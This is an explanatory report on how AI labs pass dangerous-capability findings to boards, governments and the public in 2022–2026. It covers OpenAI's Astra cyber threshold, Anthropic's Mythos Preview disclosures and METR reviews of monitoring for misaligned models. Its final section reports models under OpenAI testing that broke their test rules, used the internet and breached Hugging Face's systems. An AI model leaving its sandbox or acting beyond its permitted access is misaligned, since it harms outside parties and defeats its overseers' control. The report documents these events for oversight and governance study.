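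ChatGPT was a product launch rather than a dangerous capability finding. OpenAI called it a research preview and built it on a family of models that customers could already use, so its managers may have thought the board had nothing to decide. But if directors do not hear about a launch, they cannot ask what the pre-launch tests showed.

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, a committee separate from OpenAI's board of directors. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and GPT-4 went through this process. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

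If that account is right, the distortion is worse than telling directors nothing, because hearing that a competent committee has approved something gives them a reason to stop asking questions they might otherwise ask.

The other episode is Microsoft's test of an early version of GPT-4 in India before the joint committee had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the test at the trial. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted the company to set good precedents before the technology became more powerful. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam's summary of a New Yorker investigation.

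Accounts differ over whether Altman knew about the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says he failed to tell the board. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership had not heard about the test at the time, which would make his silence innocent. But it also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, so somebody at the company must have known about the plan.

Microsoft's account changed too. In a statement published by Semafor in February 2023, the company said it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The statement didn't rule out a later switch to GPT-4, but few readers would have inferred one. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Madhyamam reported that Microsoft eventually confirmed they had involved it.

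Managers may also have received false reports of approval. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board.

None of these witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to remove Altman, and Musk's lawyers chose what to put before the jury. When a lawyer asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. But the verdict does not settle what the directors were told, because Musk's claim, as the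 Piedmont Exedra summarises it, was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. The India test has the best support of these episodes, because Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. The claim about the three approvals is the most serious, and it should be easy to check if the joint committee kept minutes.

Some information reached the directors without passing through the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 that, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he had sent a 52-page memo about Altman to the independent directors rather than the full board, which included Altman.

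### The written route inside OpenAI

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after the dispute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the version of April 2025, which the company had not revised by early September 2026. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets a "High" and a more dangerous "Critical" threshold for each. A finding travels as follows:

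1. Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. It must include any observations that should affect how a reader interprets the results. OpenAI does not specify who writes it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research, which may include work by outside experts.
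3. If the model needs new safeguards, staff describe them in a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.
4. The group sends its recommendation and reasons to the chief executive, or to someone the chief executive has designated, who makes the decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different one.

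The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the last word within the group. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This prevents the group from holding up an urgent response, but it also allows a release before the group has finished its work.

The duty to record caveats applies to the two staff reports, but nobody has to send either one to the directors unless they ask. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can request the rest, but a director in 2022 who had never heard of the India test would not have known to request the review of it. Employees may also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

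OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional company, reported this testimony but found no public details of when or why the committee asked for the delays.

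After that restructuring, in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require the company to halt a release. The coalition Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to use this power well. All the committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence of staff who work on oversight. The committee could therefore demand the full record of a test and have nobody with time to read it. By September 2026, every director except Kolter sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization".

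A second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with California's law and the EU Code. That board and the Safety and Security Committee both see material changes to the framework. For decisions about individual models, the framework refers back to the 2025 route.

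OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. This change could put testers closer to the people who build the models, but it could also leave no single team responsible for making sure a finding reaches the Safety Advisory Group intact.

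### The route inside Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in 2025, staff compiled a Capability Report on a model that might have reached a new danger threshold and sent it to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who together decided whether to proceed. If they chose to proceed, they first had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust and share the Capability Report and any expert feedback with them. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

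The officer also had to notify the board promptly of any breach of the policy that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Staff could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and a separate process sent complaints about the officer's own conduct to directors.

| | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the summary | Staff, with no author specified | Staff, with no author specified |
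| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
| What directors receive without asking | "Visibility into processes" | Any decision to proceed, with the report and feedback behind it |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board, through its ordinary powers over management |

Anthropic's directors were therefore better able to check a conclusion against its evidence, while OpenAI's had a more explicit power to reverse one. Anthropic's policy required the company to inform the board and the Trust but not to get their consent. The Trust could respond to a bad decision only by changing who sat on the board, which is too slow to stop a release.

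Anthropic has since moved towards periodic risk reports that cover several models at once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) tried out the format in October 2025. Four named people wrote the report, two colleagues wrote an internal review, and METR, an independent group that tests AI models, wrote an external one. Anthropic published all three, so readers could see who had drawn the conclusion and where the reviewers disagreed. But the newer reports are long. The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, and a busy director may read little more than its ratings.

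### Astra crosses OpenAI's highest cyber threshold

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after giving the news to Axios first. Astra had not harmed anyone, so none of the incident-reporting rules required the announcement. The public still learned of the finding within a day, the shortest fixed deadline in any of those rules.

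OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold. These steps were partly a response to the Hugging Face intrusion in July, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

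On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the test's material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

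OpenAI's written announcement said that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". At a press briefing the same day, OpenAI vice-president Amelia Glaese described the ability in nearly the same words, but left out that condition in the remark quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The condition matters to defenders because most users would not get the access in question.

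Others also described the consequences of the finding more mildly than the framework did. For a model at the Critical cyber level, the Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Axios' wording is closer to what OpenAI did, since work that met the new security rules continued.

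OpenAI can argue that in August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that by the time it confirmed the level, it judged its safeguards sufficient. Elsewhere, the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. But OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which suggests that the stricter rule should have applied from 7 August. OpenAI had also said in the Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI instead improvised safeguards when it needed them. This makes oversight harder because directors reviewing the decision had no standard set in advance to compare it with.

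OpenAI's three announcements do not identify who made any of these decisions. They use "we" throughout and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board. Under the framework, the group should have advised, the chief executive or a designee should have decided, and the Safety and Security Committee could have reversed the decision. Kolter testified three months before the Astra finding, so his testimony cannot show who made them. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose when the committee had required safeguards or delayed models.

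OpenAI released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. In the system card, the technical report released with it, OpenAI (2026) described the model as the company's first to reach the Critical cyber level.

The company also asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, objected that the cost could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such monitoring would produce more findings, but it would not by itself require anyone to report them to the board.

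### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its newest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. He said the delay could be extended if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

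Amodei gave separate reasons for the two restrictions. Anthropic held back the general release because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. It limited internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The first restriction addresses misuse by criminals, and the second addresses unauthorised actions by the model itself. A director told only of "a six-week security delay" would not know which problem remained if one were solved by January.

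OpenAI reported that a model had reached a named capability threshold, while Amodei attributed the postponed release to a shortcoming in safeguards. The remarks that Johnson quotes include no test score or threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the model would be without improved safeguards.

Johnson's account attributes the decision to the company and does not mention the board, the Trust or the responsible scaling officer. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer would have made the decision, and they would have needed to inform the board before a release but not before a delay. This rule is reasonable when delaying is the cautious choice, but it means the board could first receive the evidence after management has already decided to launch.

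Amodei also announced that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. The evaluators may be able to examine original evidence that a director would normally see only in summary.

### What METR saw and the public did not

METR's reviews show how much can depend on which version of a document someone reads. In March 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had given METR an unredacted version of the report and other material, and METR lists five passages of text among the evidence that was not public. Anthropic also revised the report during the review. METR assessed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public text to change to resemble the later one.

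In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, again using non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Misaligned models pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR reviewed that section and, in a review published on 20 October, gave "low" as its best guess. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would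 detect a higher risk.

The private version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring, even though the overall rating may have been correct. The one-line summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate, but it would omit that METR's agreement depends on the models staying limited.

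Redaction does not always have this effect. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Such a statement is easy to include and lets readers know whether the missing pages would change their minds without revealing what is in them, although they have to trust METR.

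### Internal audit as a line to the board

Large companies in other industries often use internal audit to give their boards a separate source of information. Internal auditors check how an organisation manages its risks and report directly to the board, so their findings do not have to pass through the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain how AI developers could do the same in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They found little evidence that the outside checks developers already commission cover governance across the whole company.

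The EU Code of Practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management works, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose employees, outsiders or both to do the assessment.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, the systems around them, and governance. A model audit might check whether a dangerous capability test measures what it is meant to. It gives the most direct evidence about the hazard, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. A systems audit might test whether monitoring catches misuse in practice. A governance audit examines who makes decisions and how concerns reach them. It costs less, disrupts less, and stays valid longer.

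The cheapest of these audits would also have been the most useful to OpenAI's directors in 2022. An auditor could have compared what Altman told the board with the joint committee's records and found that he had claimed three approvals when the records showed one, without knowing how GPT-4 worked. An auditor could now sample Capabilities Reports and trace which caveats reached the chief executive and which reached the directors.

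Timing is a more serious difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases, most of them long after the fact. Quarterly or continuous audits would be more timely but would take up more of the safety staff's time. Auditors who see test records and code can give the board better evidence, but each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. An outside firm would look more independent than employees but pose a higher security risk. As a compromise, Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal chief auditor handle the most sensitive material and bring in outside specialists for the rest.

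## Claude Mythos Preview and the order in which governments and companies learned of it, 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's testers found that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. The maintainers of that software had to fix the flaws, and until they did, banks, utilities and government agencies had to protect their own networks. The model had not hurt anyone, so the reporting deadlines triggered by harm did not apply. Apart from whatever it reported in its next quarterly summary to California, Anthropic could largely decide whom to tell, in what order, and whether to provide the model or only describe it.

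### How Anthropic measured the model's hacking ability

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. They ran many copies at once, each focused on a different file, and began with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy of the model then discarded trivial reports, and human contractors checked the most serious of the rest before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers. Because nobody had reported these flaws before, the model could not have remembered them from its training.

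Claude Mythos Preview found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were less concerned about its skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into complete attacks, which was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

The researchers compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in an old version of Firefox that the maintainers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. But the target lacked some of the defences of a real browser, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and almost every success used the same two flaws. When the researchers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

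Outside testers also tried an early version on simulated networks. It completed a corporate network attack that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running programs). The testers concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself. They considered this a minimum because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

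### What the short announcement left out

Anthropic published three accounts of the model on 7 April: a system card of more than 240 pages, a long technical post by Carlini and colleagues, and *Project Glasswing* (2026), a short announcement for general readers. The announcement omits some of the caveats in the technical post.

According to the announcement, the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain how severe these were. Contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The estimate of thousands assumes that the unchecked reports are equally reliable. They may not be, since Anthropic sends the most serious-looking reports to the contractors first.

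One of the announcement's three examples is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues add that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack. The announcement omits both points, which makes the finding look more alarming, though it doesn't make the announcement false. A busy minister or bank executive is more likely to read the announcement than the technical post.

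The system card could mislead a hurried reader in the opposite direction. Its overall conclusion under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that catastrophic risks "remain low", covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic states in a footnote that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. Management therefore made its most important safety decision of the spring, to withhold the model, outside the policy's written process.

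### Whether the finding was overstated

The best-known complaint came from David Sacks, an investor who co-leads one of President Trump's advisory councils. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes Sacks as saying that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". The word "basically" suggests that Sacks was paraphrasing, and Anthropic has publicly described Mythos as a general-purpose model whose skills also help defenders. If Amodei put it that way in private, officials heard a more frightening description than the public did.

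Independent evidence supports a more limited claim. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found the model better than its predecessors but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The maintainers of the three programs Anthropic used as examples accepted the reports and fixed the flaws.

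Outsiders still could not see most of the evidence in April, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing the others would have helped criminals. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a flaw, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April. This makes it hard to invent evidence later, though it does not help readers decide how worried to be now.

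Anthropic also had a commercial interest in alarm about software flaws, which could bring in customers. It gave its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model and planned to charge them after that. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender who gains from alarm is least believable when reporting a severe finding. But Anthropic also gave up the revenue from a general release, and a company that only wanted publicity could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway. On balance, the claim that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws far better than earlier models is well supported. In April, Anthropic told general readers that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, presenting as fact what was then a reasonable extrapolation.

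### Who knew before 7 April

Anthropic's staff got the model first. The company spent 24 hours checking that an early version would not damage its internal systems, a check it had never done before, and opened the model to staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The hacking results seem to have come somewhat later, since Carlini and colleagues describe them as work from the month before they wrote.

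In March Anthropic told the public that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6 but not of a successor that staff were already using. Whoever wrote the statement may not have known this yet, but defenders who relied on it would have expected more time to prepare than they had.

Selected companies came next. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April.

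The public learned of the model by accident, after Anthropic left a draft blog post about it in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. Fortune (2026) reported on the draft on 26 March, and the company then confirmed that "early access customers" were trying out a model it considered "a step change".

Senior officials heard about Mythos at around the same time. Vice President JD Vance became more worried after a White House briefing on the model, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. On a call about a week before the announcement, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology chief executives about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyber attacks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, lists Amodei and the heads of Alphabet,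 OpenAI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike as participants. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* adds Elon Musk of xAI.

A week after that call, Anthropic named Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among its partners, so some people on the call may already have been testing the model while others were hearing a description of it.

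### Project Glasswing and the later briefings

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to the model. The company named eleven partners on 7 April. Nine were technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic did not name the more than 40 other organisations with access. It said they build or maintain critical software, but did not explain how it had chosen them from the many organisations that do. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

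Banks learned of the danger through access to the model or a warning from officials. JPMorganChase got access, and its security chief promised "a rigorous, independent approach" to deciding what to do next, in a statement reproduced by ASIS International. In the week of the announcement, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, urgently summoned the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to warn them about the model, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* notes that none of Anthropic's published examples specifically concerned a financial institution. The officials may have had further evidence, or they may have reasoned that banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else.

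On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies wanted to join the organisations with access. Fortune (2026) reported that a European Commission spokesman said the same day that Anthropic was in talks with the EU about its models, including some it had not released in Europe. His remark does not show whether the Commission had heard anything beyond what Anthropic had published.

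The technology chiefs of US federal agencies received briefings on 7 and 8 May, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee received one in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. Press coverage of Mythos had begun six weeks before the technology chiefs' briefings.

The table shows when each recipient first heard about the model from Anthropic or officials and when each first got access to it, as far as is known from published accounts.

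| Recipient | First known briefing or warning | First known access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Not applicable | 24 February |
| Project Glasswing's first partners | Before 7 April | March, for many of them |
| OpenAI and xAI | Officials' call, about a week before 7 April | Not known |
| Commerce Department, including CAISI | April or earlier | April or earlier |
| National Security Agency | Not known | April or earlier |
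| CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency | April or earlier | June |
| Large US banks | Week of 7 April | JPMorganChase by 7 April, others soon after |
| European Commission | In talks by 17 April | Not known |
| Federal agencies' technology chiefs | 7 and 8 May | Differed by agency |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Mid-May | Not known |
| The public | None before the press report of 26 March | None |

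### Why CISA had a briefing but no model

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American civilian systems, from banks to power plants. Companies in these industries look to it for threat intelligence and advice on what to deal with first. In April, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA but that the agency did not have access to the model. CAISI was reportedly testing it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, was using it.

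CISA could repeat Anthropic's warning to a water company, but it could not run the model on the company's software to check whether the warning applied.

One possible explanation is that CISA was too weak to press for access. It had lost more than a third of its staff, its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like", and Trump had proposed cutting up to $707 million from its budget. Axios reported these problems but said it was unclear whether they had slowed the agency down.

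Another possible explanation is the government's quarrel with Anthropic. A few weeks before the announcement, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Trump had ordered the government to stop using its products. This did not stop the NSA, even though it is part of the Defense Department, which had applied the label. But a civilian agency facing budget cuts may have been more reluctant than a powerful intelligence agency to ignore a presidential order. By the end of April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

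Anthropic's selection rule may have mattered too. The company looked for organisations that build or maintain critical software, whereas CISA mainly advises and coordinates the organisations that depend on that software. Neither Anthropic nor CISA has given this as the reason, and both declined to comment to Axios.

The evidence fits best with a slow decision at the White House. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies, and the administration had been moving influence over cyber policy from CISA to his office. CISA got full access in roughly the second week of June, soon after Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reports that Cairncross's office had still not set clear rules on how CISA should use the model. Federal technology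 leaders had also complained privately that the office had not briefed them properly on using it. Staff cuts at CISA would not explain why another office had failed to write the rules. But this explanation is inferred from timing and anonymous sources, and several causes could have worked together.

### Protection for the public, or a head start for large firms

Anthropic justifies telling a few organisations first by arguing that their work protects everyone else. When the maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fix a flaw, a small hospital outside Project Glasswing gets the repair in its next update. A general release would have given criminals the same ability to find flaws before most of the repairs existed. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers maintain much of this shared software.

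By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The count does not show how many they had fixed, or how many were in software that other people use. Axios reported in April that organisations with access were mostly looking for weaknesses in their own networks. A bank that secures its own network protects its customers but does nothing for a smaller bank, which may become the easier target.

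The order of access also favoured organisations that were already well defended. The eleven partners Anthropic named in April included several of the largest companies in the world, most of them with large security teams. Power, water and healthcare companies had to wait until 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations.

The case for restricting the model is stronger than the case for restricting briefings about it. Each additional organisation with access to the model gives someone another opportunity to steal or misuse that access. Anthropic could have briefed hospitals and water companies in March on how to prepare, at much less risk. Carlini and colleagues did end their 7 April post with advice that any defender could read. The delay may have done little harm to a well-informed security team, but more to a town's water company that has nobody whose job is to read such posts.

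Any head start was also likely to be short. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up in general performance with American models newer than Mythos Preview. That comparison did not measure hacking ability, but it suggests that defenders had months rather than years to prepare.

### The White House and the choice of who gets a new model

From June the government began to make some of these choices itself. The executive order of 2 June asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described participation as voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two newer Anthropic models. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s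 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everybody. American defenders therefore lost access too, although the order was meant to keep a dangerous tool from adversaries.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of large American companies and agencies. The same day OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had agreed to the restriction at the government's request and did not want it to "become the long-term default". The Commerce Department lifted its ban on the Anthropic models at the end of the month.

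In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House was now dictating which companies could use the newest models before general release. The report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two anonymous sources. One said future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

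OpenAI's June statement is better evidence than either the anonymous sources or the denial, because the company made it openly and had little reason to invent it. It shows that the administration had approved customers for at least one model. The official's words could still be narrowly true, since a company that agrees to a request has formally made its own decision. But Anthropic had just seen what the government could do to a company's models, which made a request harder to refuse. The claim about all future releases has much weaker support.

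The story also changed when Quartz (2026) summarised the CNBC report. Quartz stated that Fable 5 was still restricted, although CNBC had reported that the government had restored access to both models.

CNBC linked the new controls to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched on 14 July. But the launch statement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (White House, 2026), describes Gold Eagle's job as collecting reports of flaws from government and industry, deciding which are most urgent, and sending defenders instructions for fixing them. It does not mention choosing who may use a model.

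A clearinghouse could partly fill the gap left by CISA's late access, because a water company would no longer need to know someone at Anthropic to hear about a flaw in its software. But Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix anything, and the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would work with CISA's existing programmes, or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The last omission is serious because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a hostile state. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

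In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. The government kept control instead. At a White House meeting on 4 August, the leading developers agreed to a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that the models it covers, its thresholds, and the list of "trusted partners" who get early access were also secret, and that smaller AI companies objected. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result de facto licensing that was voluntary "in name only".

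Companies outside the list also had a practical problem. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about the trusted-partner programme, whereas companies that wanted early access had at least known whom to ask when Anthropic chose the partners. On 6 October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access and moved the members of Project Glasswing into it. Security teams can apply directly, but Anthropic's brief announcement does not mention whether the government has a say in who is accepted.

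## Warning signs in OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

Anthropic's managers learned early what Mythos Preview could do, and the later disputes were about whom they told next. At OpenAI that summer, the evidence stayed at lower levels of the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. More than six weeks earlier, some OpenAI employees had seen models breaking the rules of their tests. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled its security response did not know what those employees had seen.

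Nearly all the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI, mainly from a technical report of 26 August and a shorter post of the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew. Mission Local also reports that the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives 7 to 13 July, and neither period includes May.

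### From the first sighting to the public statement

The dates below follow OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days until the next row |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees models communicating and using the internet against the rules | 32 |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigate an alert and advise that the test can continue | 8 |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident (tests resume on 7 July) | 6 |
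| 11 July | The breach of Hugging Face begins | 5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing its source | 4 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach with its own tests and tells Hugging Face | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

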